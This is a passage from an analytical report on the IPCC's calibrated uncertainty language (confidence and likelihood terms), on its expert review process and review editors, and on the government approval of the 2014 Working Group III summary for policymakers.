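Janzwood interviewed 14 people who had worked on the land and ocean reports. They were lead authors from four chapters and members of the IPCC Bureau who trained and supported authors. Only two had contributed to a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about Working Group I authors, who use likelihood most.

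Most of the interviewees read the confidence level off the grid of ratings for evidence and agreement, so that limited evidence with high agreement became medium confidence. The guidance contains no such formula. Two interviewees thought that the ratings described the literature, while a confidence level meant that the authors personally stood behind the finding. Janzwood was not persuaded by this distinction, since authors also use their own judgment when they decide how much research is enough or which studies are good.

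Some chapter teams wrote their sections without grades and added them once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. One author had been strongly encouraged to end each section with a graded sentence. Both habits put the traceable account at risk. If a team chooses a grade after writing the text, the text cannot explain how the team reached it unless someone adds the reasoning later.

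Authors also commonly merged two graded findings from a chapter into one broader finding with a single grade. That grade is a new judgment, and the reasons for the two original grades do not fully explain it. One author said the team had been careful to keep the merged finding clearly traceable to the evidence. The 2010 guidance does not describe how to combine grades.

The land report says that large changes in land use "will likely be necessary", using "likely" in its everyday sense rather than to express a probability. One author described having to reword sentences repeatedly to avoid this. Two chapters put large numbers of grades into colour-coded tables, and an author said that teams designing such graphics were mostly improvising. Interviewees blamed lack of time more than anything else. Most did their IPCC work on top of a full-time job, and special reports have shorter deadlines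 than the main assessments.

### A test of the experts

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of experts who were contributing to AR6 and its special reports. In 2018, 346 people opened the online survey, but many skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists answered, and 13 of them (81%) said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Experts from all disciplines found the guidance about equally clear and useful, which suggests that difficulty understanding it does not explain why social scientists and engineers followed it less often.

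The experts in the survey were then asked which confidence level they would assign to each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. The levels they chose rose with both ratings, but slightly more with evidence. Low evidence with low agreement is the one combination for which the guidance tells authors to use the summary terms alone, but only 12% of the experts took the option of not assigning a level to it.

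Next, the experts gave numerical ranges for two likelihood terms, each paired with high or medium confidence. An answer counted as correct if its whole range fell within the guidance's range for that term.

| Phrase | Range in the guidance | Answers within that range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
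| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The result for "very unlikely" was poor partly because the target was narrow. The experts' ranges averaged 16 percentage points, and no range wider than 10 points could count as correct. A narrow target does not explain the result for "likely", where the target was 34 points wide and the experts' ranges averaged only 25.

"Likely" has the same definition at every confidence level, yet "medium confidence" made the experts' ranges about 3 points wider and moved them towards 50%. Many of the people who write these phrases evidently treat a lower confidence level as a reason to change the probability.

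The survey also tested whether the experts answered differently when they saw a phrase in a real IPCC sentence. Its abstract says the ranges were wider in context, but the results section gives a slightly narrower average in context (19 points) than without it (21 points).

### Two readings of confidence and likelihood

The experts' answers reflect an old ambiguity in the IPCC's system. When authors write "very likely", they may be giving their overall judgment of whether the finding is true. On this reading, confidence expresses the same kind of judgment for findings without numbers, and "very high confidence" means much the same as "very likely". The philosopher Wüthrich (2017) called this the substitutional interpretation. It fits the AR4 scales, which gave each confidence level a numerical chance of being correct.

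On the other reading, "very likely" only describes the result of a statistical analysis or a set of model runs, and confidence is a rating of how far to trust that result. Someone could then have low confidence in a "very likely" finding because the model behind it is crude. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes the scales this way, with likelihood as direct uncertainty about the outcome and confidence as indirect uncertainty about the underlying science.

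The 2010 guidance favours the second reading, since it says that confidence is not a probability. Most of Janzwood's interviewees shared that view, but one said that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust in practice. Published work also mixes confidence with likelihood. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", a phrase it argues the IPCC should use routinely because courts use similar wording.

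Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence, but both AR5 and AR6 gave "likely" ranges for sea-level rise with medium confidence. An author who worked on glacier projections for the ocean report told Janzwood that the team had good numerical results but reported medium confidence instead of a likelihood because the models were simple. The team had not done this consistently and was unsure whether it should.

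A third option is to lower the likelihood itself. For AR5, two studies gave 90% ranges for the warming that greenhouse gases had caused since 1951. The combined range was 0.5–1.3°C, which would normally be "very likely". The IPCC authors called it only "likely", to allow for sources of error that the studies had not covered. A reader who sees "likely" in the summary cannot tell whether the statistics were weak or the authors downgraded a stronger result.

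### Wider ranges with higher confidence

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*, tried to remove the ambiguity with a mathematical model. They began with AR5's findings that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" above 6°C, with medium confidence. If there is at least a 66% chance that the value is between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, there is at most about a one-third chance that it is above 6°C. That conclusion follows from a high-confidence finding, so it seems to deserve high confidence too. But AR5 gave only medium confidence to its statement about values above 6°C.

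The conflict disappears if confidence applies to the probability range rather than the outcome. The authors can have high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below a third and medium confidence that it is below a tenth, because the second range is narrower.

To apply the model, a team collects the probability distributions it considers possible and sorts them by plausibility. The most plausible ones form a small set. Adding less plausible ones produces larger sets, each containing the smaller ones, and larger sets correspond to higher confidence levels. The probability range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest value that any distribution in the set gives it.

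Suppose the team from the invented river basin wants to project how much earlier spring floods will peak by 2060. It has five distributions, each from a different way of modelling snowmelt, and considers two of them, A and B, the most plausible.

| Distribution | Less than 5 days earlier | 5–14 days earlier | More than 14 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| B | 21% | 70% | 9% |
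| C | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| D | 22% | 60% | 18% |
| E | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| **Medium confidence (A and B)** | 21–28% | 68–70% | 4–9% |
| **High confidence (all five)** | 15–47% | 51–70% | 2–30% |

The team can report that a shift of more than 14 days is "very unlikely" with medium confidence, because 4–9% falls within 0–10%. It can also report that such a shift is "unlikely" with high confidence, because 2–30% falls within 0–33%. Both statements are correct and come from the same five distributions. For a shift of 5–14 days, the team has medium confidence in "likely" and high confidence only in "more likely than not".

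The two statements are useful for different decisions. In Hill's decision theory, which underlies the model, a choice with more at stake calls for more confidence. An official setting the date of a riverside spring festival might accept the medium-confidence range and ignore a chance of at most 9%. An engineer designing a dam should use the high-confidence range and prepare for a chance of up to 30%.

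This trade-off also arises with the burning embers, where experts could raise their confidence by widening a temperature range. The guidance does not clearly allow the same trade-off for likelihoods. It implies that authors first decide how confident they are about an outcome and then assign a probability, so each outcome has only one confidence level.

In the survey by Kause and colleagues, experts gave wider ranges for medium confidence than for high. This need not contradict the model, because the experts were answering a different question. The model starts with the evidence and finds a range for each confidence level, whereas the experts started with a published phrase and had to say which numbers it represented. An expert who distrusts a medium-confidence "likely" might widen the range until they trust it, which is the same trade-off between width and confidence. The survey cannot show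 whether the experts reasoned this way.

### Where the distributions come from

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not use the model coherently, mainly because author teams lack a suitable set of distributions to sort. Each distribution would have to express a reasonable opinion based on all the evidence. Sherwood and colleagues produced one of the few such distributions for climate sensitivity, and most other quantities have received far less attention. Even with a full set, nobody has a principled way to rank one choice of starting assumptions above another.

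Helgeson and his colleagues seem to have meant published distributions, but most of those use only part of the evidence. In AR6, for example, process understanding alone allowed much higher climate sensitivities than the combined evidence did, because the other evidence made those values less likely. A team that took the lowest and highest probabilities from separate studies would lose what the combined evidence shows, and could produce a range that no informed person believes.

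This is a strong objection to calculating confidence levels mechanically, but a weaker one to the idea that confidence should refer to a stated probability range. A team can decide by discussion that it has high confidence in "unlikely" and only medium confidence in "very unlikely", and then check that its other findings are consistent with this. Helgeson and his colleagues suggested such a check themselves and expected it to need no more than two sets in most cases. It would have revealed the apparent conflict in the AR5 findings before publication.

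### What kind of probability a likelihood is

The model assumes that likelihoods are probabilities that a decision-maker can use. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) doubts that they generally are, because the IPCC takes its numbers from both classical and Bayesian statistics. A classical 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90% of many repeated studies, whereas a Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions.

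AR6 combined Bayesian and classical estimates of a single quantity, the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. One Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17°C and one classical study gave 0.92–1.30°C. The IPCC authors took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered the results of these and a third study, and called that range, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely". Because the range combines both kinds of estimate, "likely" here expresses neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief.

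Dethier concludes that a likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the method the IPCC authors consider best. This "thin" interpretation lets the IPCC summarise studies with different methods without choosing between schools of statistics, but it also means that readers should not simply insert the number into a cost-benefit calculation.

Dethier describes what the IPCC does now, and Helgeson and his colleagues propose what it should do, so both accounts can be right. Someone who wants to know how well the evidence supports human-caused warming can use the thin score as it is. A flood planner who multiplies a probability by the cost of damage needs the stronger kind of number that the model is meant to supply, and would have to check the chapter to see whether the IPCC's figure qualifies.

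Dethier also offers a rule for authors who have doubts about a statistical result. If they are fairly sure that an unexamined source of error would weaken the finding, they should lower the likelihood. If they do not know whether the error would weaken or strengthen it, they should keep the likelihood and express their doubt through the confidence level. Real cases will often fall in between, but a team that followed the rule could at least state in the traceable account which adjustment it made and why.

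### How readers understand the terms

Readers may interpret a term differently even when authors agree on it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues had people read sentences from the 2007 report and put numbers on the probability terms. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions even when people could see those definitions, so a table of terms at the front of a report is not enough.

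In a later study, run in many countries and published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues found that the public read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For example, someone might take "very likely" to mean 70%, although the IPCC defines it as at least 90%. Printing the range next to the word, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought people's answers closer to the definitions. Kause and colleagues recommend this format, as do Herrando-Pérez and colleagues. It adds a few characters per finding and does not require authors to agree on a theory of probability.

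Numbers would not prevent every misreading, since people also interpret a term based on what they already believe about the subject. Specialists make mistakes too. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues state that AR4 rated the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers by 2035 as "very likely", the same misreading the Sunday Times had made.

### Proposals for change

The IPCC knew about many of these problems before AR6 but kept the 2010 guidance so that the new assessment would be consistent with AR5. According to Janzwood, this was the first time in over 20 years that the IPCC had not updated the guidance before a main assessment. Researchers have suggested changes ranging from small clarifications to a new scale.

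| Proposal | Main change |
|---|---|
| Mach and colleagues | Replace confidence with five categories of scientific understanding (limited, emerging, medium, divergent, robust) and, where possible, report likelihood alone |
| Helgeson, Bradley and Hill | Attach confidence to a probability range, with wider ranges at higher confidence |
| Janzwood | Keep the scales, pair likelihoods with a confidence level for the finding, and have each chapter publish its rules for turning evidence and agreement into confidence |
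| Herrando-Pérez and colleagues | Add a top grade for established facts and print numbers beside likelihood terms |
| Dethier | Clarify when authors should lower a likelihood and when they should qualify it with confidence |

Mach and colleagues suggested categories that include "emerging" and "divergent", which describe different reasons for doubt. Using these categories would restore a distinction that has almost disappeared from the summaries. But reporting likelihood without a confidence level would make the 1990 and 2013 findings on climate sensitivity look the same. Both gave the same likely range, although the 2013 finding was based on far more research.

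Both scales remain in use for the AR7 draft that experts reviewed in 2026.

### The case for flexibility

A defender of the current system can reply that variation is a strength, because a physicist with hundreds of model runs and a sociologist with thirty interviews have different kinds of evidence, and a strict common procedure would suit only one of them. The counts partly support this. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms in the chapters came from a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's Working Group I authors. Those authors had more numerical results to report.

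Some social scientists think the system is not flexible enough. One expert told Kause and colleagues that findings about values and human choices were being "shoehorned" into the language of confidence. Another asked how anyone could state the likelihood that mainstream economics is right. A third used only the ratings for evidence and agreement, because a single confidence level would hide the difference between them.

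These are good reasons to let authors choose the scale that fits their evidence, but not to let them use the same word in different senses. Janzwood found different interpretations even among authors who worked on the same chapter and assessed much the same literature, so differences between disciplines cannot fully explain the inconsistency. Flexibility also helps readers less than it seems to, because the ratings that best suit qualitative research are the ones authors remove from the summaries.

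Janzwood suggested that each chapter set its own rules at the start and publish them, which would keep most of the benefit. A sociology team could decide never to convert its ratings into confidence, and a modelling team could decide to lower likelihoods for known errors. Readers would then know what each team meant, and reviewers could check whether it had followed its own rules. Someone would still have to do that checking, and one of Janzwood's interviewees suggested giving review editors a bigger role in it. Janzwood proposed appointing an extra review editor, for one or more chapters, to monitor the use of calibrated language.

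## The record of review comments and the work of review editors

Janzwood proposed an extra review editor for calibrated language, who would have many comments to read. According to *Peer Review*, the three Working Groups received 199,630 comments on their AR6 reports: about 78,000 for Working Group I, 62,418 for Working Group II and 59,212 for Working Group III. AR4 as a whole received more than 90,000. The IPCC's AR6 total of 206,478 covers all volumes, so it probably includes the Synthesis Report.

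The IPCC publishes the review comments with the authors' replies, so outsiders can check which grades reviewers challenged and what the authors did in response. Few researchers have used this record. The most thorough study, *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2022), analysed the AR4 and AR5 files, mainly those of Working Group II. The table combines its AR5 figures with AR6 figures from IEAGHG (2022), a research programme on greenhouse gas technologies.

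| Working Group II report | First-order draft | Second-order draft | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | – | – | More than 37,000 |
| AR5 (2014) | 19,598 | 28,544 | – |
| AR6 (2022) | More than 16,000 | More than 40,000 | 62,418 |

Reviewers wrote fewer comments on the first draft in AR6 than in AR5, but about 40% more on the second. Comments on the second draft are more awkward for authors, who by then have only one full revision left.

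The number of authors has not kept pace. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) notes that author teams in Working Group I shrank between AR5 and AR6. The timing adds to the work. *Peer Review* describes a gap of about four months while support staff format and distribute the first-order draft, wait for comments and compile them. The authors keep revising in the meantime, so the comments refer to pages that have already changed, and the authors have to move between the spreadsheet, the old draft and the new one. *Peer Review* calls the process chaotic but credits it with dramatically improving the draft.

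### Who comments

Palutikof and colleagues asked whether the reviewers were representative, whether they covered the whole text and whether their comments were useful. They concluded that the process was fit for purpose. Several of the group, including Mastrandrea, Mach and Field, had helped write the 2010 guidance, so the conclusion comes partly from insiders, but they based it on counts that others can repeat.

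| Expert reviewers | AR4 | From developed countries | AR5 | From developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | 619 | 93% | 1,090 | 87% |
| Working Group II | 1,126 | 81% | – | – |
| Working Group III | 468 | 87% | 836 | 83% |

Working Group II has no AR5 figures in the table because it published a single list of reviewers and contributors. Of the 2,311 people on that list, 80% came from developed countries. The list included people from 67 developing countries, but 37 of those countries had only one or two people on it. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada together provided around half of the reviewers in Working Groups I and II and a third in Working Group III.

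Some developing countries are supplying more reviewers. No developing country had more than 15 reviewers in Working Group III for AR4, but China had 30 and India 20 for AR5. Personal contacts also seem to affect how many reviewers a country has. Working Group III had 61 Dutch reviewers when one of its co-chairs was Dutch and 21 in the next assessment. The number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair.

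The IPCC lists reviewers by country but not by sex or discipline, so Palutikof and colleagues could not study either, though *Peer Review* reports that most reviewers are men. The lists show that about a tenth of reviewers in Working Groups II and III also had another role in the assessment, such as lead author. In Working Group I the share was about a fifth, so people inside the process did part of the "external" review there.

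Governments take part in the review unevenly. In AR5, 452 experts but only 33 governments commented on Working Group II's second-order draft. Some governments recruit reviewers from universities and combine their comments, while many send none.

Support staff fill some of the gaps in the review. They wrote about a quarter of the comments on the four AR5 chapters that Palutikof and colleagues examined closely. The first draft of the Central and South America chapter received only 391 comments, almost half of them from staff, and the review would probably have been inadequate without the staff comments. However, not every Working Group lets its staff review the science.

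### Where the comments fall

Palutikof and colleagues divided every Working Group II chapter into 20 equal blocks and counted the comments on each to see whether reviewers read to the end. The first quarter of a chapter attracted 35% of the comments and the last quarter 18%. Executive summaries, which come first and attract attention, explain little of this decline, because it remained when the researchers removed them.

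A page may get few comments because it is good or because it introduces the rest of the chapter, so the researchers read the pages with the fewest comments in eight chapters. In AR5, 22% of these pages gave context or an overview, but 70% were ordinary main text, often on a specialised topic. The other 8% were boxes or case studies, and the Himalayan glacier claim had also appeared in a case study.

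Controversial subjects, by contrast, draw a disproportionate number of comments. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, was a minor topic in one AR5 chapter, yet a page and a half on it drew 53 comments on the first draft, or about 35 per page, compared with a chapter average of 10. The authors had to spend time on these comments that they could have spent on pages that drew hardly any.

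The researchers also classified the comments on the four AR5 chapters by content. They started with ten categories but merged them into five because the two people sorting the comments disagreed too often. Comments on the science made up 48% of the first round and 54% of the second. Minor comments, such as typo corrections or praise, made up 13% and 10%. Comments on science, references and policy made up 70% of the total, and Palutikof and colleagues inferred that most comments help authors improve the substance of a chapter.

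That inference is plausible, but the categories record what a comment is about rather than whether it is right. The "policy" group also combines requests for confidence or likelihood terms with requests for more policy-relevant material, so the study cannot show how often reviewers question a grade. The study did not examine the authors' replies either, so anyone who wants to know how authors respond has to read the files.

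### Comments that challenged a grade

The second-order draft of the AR6 chapter on climate sensitivity is a good test because the final chapter explains its judgment so fully. The IPCC's file of comments on that draft is 266 pages long.

The IPCC's draft already contained the final ranges for climate sensitivity, which were likely 2.5–4°C and very likely 2–5°C. A single "high confidence" at the end of the paragraph covered both. John Church, an Australian oceanographer, was "a little sceptical that the uncertainties have been reduced so significantly". He saw no reason for the upper end of the likely range to be lower than the upper end from process understanding, and he thought the evidence from past climates supported a wider range, particularly at the top.

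The authors replied that they had improved their explanation of the upper end of the likely range. They did not change the numbers. However, the IPCC's *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (2021) quotes the approved wording, which gives only medium confidence to the 5°C limit, lower than in the earlier version. This is close to what Church's comment called for, but the reply does not mention the lower confidence, so the exchange does not show whether the comment or something else led to it.

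Two other reviewers took opposite positions on giving a confidence level beside an uncertainty range. The draft stated that the Earth system gained 406 ± 84 zettajoules of heat between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules). It also gave the planet's recent energy imbalance as 0.81 ± 0.14 W/m², with high confidence. Andrew Dessler, an American climate scientist, objected that including both a confidence level and an uncertainty range "doesn't make any sense". He preferred the heat figure, which he thought had no confidence level. The US government asked the authors to add one to the heat figure.

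The authors kept the grade on the imbalance because other statements in the same paragraph had only medium confidence. They told the US government that they had added a grade to the heat figure, yet the paragraph on heat already ended with "high confidence". In another reply, they explained that a grade at the end of a paragraph applies to all of it if the confidence is the same throughout. Dessler and the US government had both read a graded finding as ungraded, and it is useful to find such misreadings before a report goes to people who have less time to read it.

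Dessler also had a point about the guidance. The draft gave "very likely" uncertainty ranges, and authors need not state high confidence when they give a probability. The authors stated it anyway because leaving out "high" would have made it harder to see which sentences had only "medium" confidence.

Another comment, on the chapter about observed changes, led to a correction in how ranges were calculated. Panmao Zhai, a co-chair of Working Group I, noticed that some chapters gave the uncertainty of trends as 5–95% ranges and others as 10–90% ranges. Only a 5–95% range covers 90% of the probability, as "very likely" requires. For a normal distribution, a 10–90% range is about a fifth narrower. The reply in the IPCC's file accepted the comment and said that the very likely range was now calculated "correctly", as 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Support staff had clarified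 the rule only after the draft went out.

### Comments on the traceable account

Some reviewers asked about the reasoning behind a finding rather than its grade. The draft estimated that heating of the land accounted for roughly 5% of the total heat gain. The US government thought this figure was too high and "not justifiable from anything published", because the supporting paper had been submitted to a journal but was not available. The authors replied that they had made the reference clear, but did not say whether they had reconsidered the number.

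Reviewers will keep facing this problem, because authors may cite submitted papers in a draft if a journal accepts them before a cut-off date set by the IPCC (2024). The 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which helped support the climate sensitivity range, was still listed as "submitted" in the draft. Jolene Cook, a British reviewer, commented that the chapter gave this work a lot of weight without explaining its method or why it was such an advance, and she asked for a short overview. The authors replied that they now referred more clearly to the related literature, which is less than she had requested.

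Dennis Hartmann, an American climate scientist, wanted each main conclusion to appear word for word in the body of the chapter, at the end of the argument that supported it. The authors accepted the comment and said they had clarified the links from the executive summary to the text. His proposal would have made the traceable account much easier to find, because a reader could have searched the chapter for the sentence in the summary.

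Support staff had raised a more serious version of the same concern in the first review of the chapter on oceans, ice and sea level. They warned the authors that some passages used confidence or likelihood terms "without a discussion of the results of cited papers", which leaves those terms without a traceable account. In the IPCC's published file, the authors' response column appears to contain the comment again instead of an answer.

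Most replies begin with a label such as "accepted", "taken into account", "noted" or "rejected", but the labels don't reliably show how the text changed. Peter Thorne, a reviewer from Ireland, suggested swapping two sections of the climate sensitivity chapter. The authors replied "Taken into account", then explained that they had cut some repetition but had not swapped the sections. Someone counting labels would record this as a success for the reviewer. The only reliable check is to compare the drafts, which also exposed the false reports of revisions in the Himalayan glacier case.

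### Open registration and repeated comments

Almost anyone with a relevant qualification can register as a reviewer, so authors also receive comments from people who reject their main conclusions. *Peer Review* reports that some AR6 reviewers submitted blogs, personal "audits" and other self-published work as evidence.

François Gervais, a reviewer from France, complained that the climate sensitivity chapter gave too much weight to high values. He listed observations that he thought supported lower values and linked to a website's list of papers said to support low sensitivity. The authors noted that he had sent the same comment, word for word, on the first draft. They replied that many papers on the list did not show what its compilers claimed. The exchange took the authors some time, but it left a public answer to an objection that many people outside the IPCC repeat.

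Repeated comments can also come from reviewers who are not opponents. Three reviewers from Iran asked, in almost identical sentences, for the executive summary to give more prominence to land use. The authors accepted all three comments and added statements about it. The total number of comments therefore overstates the number of separate points, and an organised group could make a minor concern look widespread. Palutikof and colleagues warn of campaigns by climate change deniers and want the IPCC to keep publishing reviewers' names as a safeguard. They suggest that the IPCC could withhold the names until the assessment is over, as long as reviewers know their names will eventually be published.

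Hiding reviewers' names from the authors might also reduce the influence of reviewers' status. *Peer Review*, written by a lead author, suggests that chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists and experienced IPCC authors, and that respect for their expertise often can't be separated from respect for their status.

Serious reviewers who object to how the authors have framed an issue are harder to deal with. Many reviewers of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming were uneasy about its treatment of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. They doubted it could work on the scale the report described. The authors deflected some of this criticism by replying that the IPCC must not be "policy prescriptive". The IPCC does have this rule, but whether a technology is feasible is a scientific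 question. *Peer Review* describes the report's final wording as misleading, and its author admits to having sometimes used the same reply in AR6.

### What review editors can do

Review editors are supposed to notice such replies, but they have no veto. If they think a reply is evasive, they can only say so to the authors, the co-chairs and eventually the governments.

The workload makes even this difficult. Working Group I had 36 review editors in AR6 for 78,000 comments, or more than 2,000 each if divided evenly. But the instructions asked them to read every comment on their chapter, so most had far more. Like the authors, they were volunteers with other jobs. *Peer Review* reports that one of the three review editors on its author's chapter was exceptionally diligent and the other two were less so.

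The IPCC appoints review editors at the same time as authors, but Palutikof and colleagues found that the editors become fully active only after the authors have dealt with the comments on the first-order draft. By then, a section that no qualified person reviewed in the first round has only one review round left.

Critics can fairly say that review editors have responsibility without power. Leaving the text to the authors makes sense, though, because a review editor who could rewrite a finding would become an author of it, and nobody independent would be left to check the result. Giving review editors the power to send back inadequate replies would avoid this problem. They could insist on a reason, or on evidence that the promised revision exists, without choosing the grade.

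Connors and colleagues surveyed AR6 Working Group I authors and review editors in early 2022 and received 152 responses, 15 of them from review editors. Several respondents wanted to make review editors more accountable or to require author teams to report to the editors more regularly. Regular reports would probably help more, because editors could see which comments were still unanswered while the authors could still act on them.

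Better software would help too. Authors and editors worked in spreadsheets and had to merge them by hand after several people had edited them at once. A vice-chair of Working Group II had developed a tool to help review editors analyse comments, and support staff offered training in it. Only one survey respondent mentioned the tool when asked about the review process. That respondent, a review editor, had found that it took too much effort.

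### Proposals for the next assessment

Palutikof and colleagues made several recommendations for assessments after AR6.

- **Recognition.** The IPCC lists a reviewer's name in an annex, whether that person made one comment or hundreds. It could instead recruit a small group of reviewers for each chapter, name them on the title page and perhaps pay them. They would read every draft from beginning to end and meet the authors, with a review editor in the chair.
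- **Training.** Courses and regional workshops could bring in more reviewers from developing countries.
- **Length.** Authors should keep to the page limits from the start. Drafts often approach 100 pages, which discourages reviewers from starting or finishing. Linked tables of contents would help specialists find the right section.
- **Review editors.** They should help recruit and mentor reviewers, advise authors on making drafts shorter, and check that reviewers have covered every part of a chapter.
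- **Publication.** The IPCC should put the comments beside each chapter, in a searchable form that lets people follow a comment from one draft to the next, and publish an evaluation of the review after each assessment.

A named group of reviewers is the most promising way to get the neglected final pages reviewed, since open registration doesn't ensure that every page receives comments. The group would have to supplement the open review rather than replace it, because someone would choose its members, and *Peer Review* warns that any restriction on who may comment could provoke a backlash.

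There is some evidence that training can bring in more reviewers. Before the second review of the special report on land, the IPCC's reviewer community tried a free online course aimed at Africa. People registered under African countries then made up 16% of the report's expert reviewers, and Leo Meyer, who co-wrote the study by Palutikof and colleagues, estimated that the course brought in about half of them. In Fiji, participants at a training session reviewed the AR6 chapter on small islands and submitted their comments as a group. But organisers have found it hard to turn trainees into active reviewers, and poor internet connections in the Pacific make it difficult even to download a draft.

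Many authors surveyed by Connors and colleagues wanted to stop having to answer every comment. Some suggested dropping written replies to editorial comments, as the InterAcademy Council had proposed in 2010, and others wanted to drop replies to the whole first round, because so much of the text changes afterwards. Readers would lose almost nothing without the replies to editorial comments, but dropping first-round replies would remove the record of the stage at which authors are most able to change their minds. Other respondents defended the present system as robust and transparent.

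One author suggested using machine learning to group similar comments, so that a chapter team could see the main issues sooner. This would have put the three Iranian comments together and flagged the one that Gervais sent twice, but it would not show whether a reply was honest or a grade was justified. *Peer Review* similarly argues that software may help people process the scientific literature but may never be accepted as a substitute for expert judgment.

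The IPCC has been slow to discuss the lessons of AR6. An informal group of its outgoing leadership collected them from governments, bureau members and support staff. Governments received the group's report before their July 2023 meeting in Nairobi but did not discuss it there, according to the IPCC (2024). The IPCC (2026) has since listed amendments to its rules, including a procedure for researchers who request access to information and meetings, a revision to part of the conflict-of-interest policy and a change to the size and composition of the AR7 bureau. None of these three changes gives review editors more authority, although the first could make it easier for researchers to study how review editors work.

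In the 2026 review of Working Group I's first-order draft for AR7, experts again registered themselves, and the IPCC explicitly asked them in its reviewer guide whether the confidence and likelihood wording matched the evidence. Once the IPCC publishes the comments, researchers will be able to check whether reviewers challenged the grades more often after this request than in the AR6 files, where such challenges were scattered.

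## Government approval: the mitigation summary of 2014

Reviewers of IPCC drafts can only propose changes, but at the final step government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and every country has to agree. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates used this power to cut findings about countries' emissions and about climate agreements from the AR5 summary on mitigation, though both sets of findings stayed in the chapters.

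### How the session worked

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) is the fullest record of the week. The Bulletin reports from inside environmental negotiations, including IPCC sessions closed to the press. Delegates from 107 governments met the Working Group III authors to go through a draft summary of nearly 40 pages, condensed from a report of 15 chapters and more than 2,000 pages.

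The full meeting, or plenary, considered the text sentence by sentence. When a delegate objected, the lead authors explained the sentence or offered another wording. If that failed, the co-chairs sent the dispute to a smaller contact group of delegates and authors, which brought its text back to the plenary. If governments cannot reach consensus, the session can delete the passage, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where Working Group III co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer worked.

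Many disputes ended in a compromise on wording.

| Draft | Objection | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of emissions growth in 2000–2010 | Saudi Arabia and others wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 |
| Scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C cut emissions by 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive | Numbers kept, with figures for less ambitious scenarios added |
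| Ending fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions significantly and leave society better off | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela wanted the sentence deleted | Sentence kept, without "significant" or the benefit to society |
| Emissions by countries' income group | Several developing countries rejected the groups | Everything deleted |

### The country groups

The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. They told delegates that income explained differences in emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Dividing countries into "developed" and "developing" would have hidden how little the poorest ones emit.

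Opponents, mainly developing countries in the middle and upper income groups, feared that the figures would draw attention away from historical emissions and weaken their position in the UN climate negotiations. They also objected to grouping countries by income at a single date, which can distort a forty-year trend if some countries grew much richer in that time.

A contact group argued about this for three days. On the last day the authors offered to keep four similar groups but confine the word "income" to a footnote, and some countries still refused. Edenhofer then proposed deleting four figures:

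- carbon dioxide emissions by region;
- greenhouse gas emissions by income group;
- trends in those emissions by income group;
- carbon dioxide emissions by income group, counted both where countries produce them and where people consume the goods.

The group could not agree on replacement text either, so two paragraphs and part of a third were also deleted. One country suggested at least pointing readers to the relevant chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and the plenary removed two chapter references from the draft.

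The approved summary still named economic and population growth as the main drivers of rising carbon dioxide emissions worldwide, but it no longer showed where emissions had risen. According to *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014), the deleted material showed that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off while those from upper-middle-income countries rose quickly.

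### International cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and Zou Ji had led the chapter on international climate agreements. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces the letter of complaint Stavins had sent to the co-chairs. Delegates reached his section of the summary at about 10 pm on Friday, the last scheduled day. A contact group started an hour later with two hours to produce acceptable text, and the plenary approved the result at about 3 am.

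Stavins estimated that the group deleted almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its bold headings. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to remove a sentence. Several delegates, perhaps most, said they were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were judging research on agreements they had helped negotiate. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" and blamed the procedure, not the delegates.

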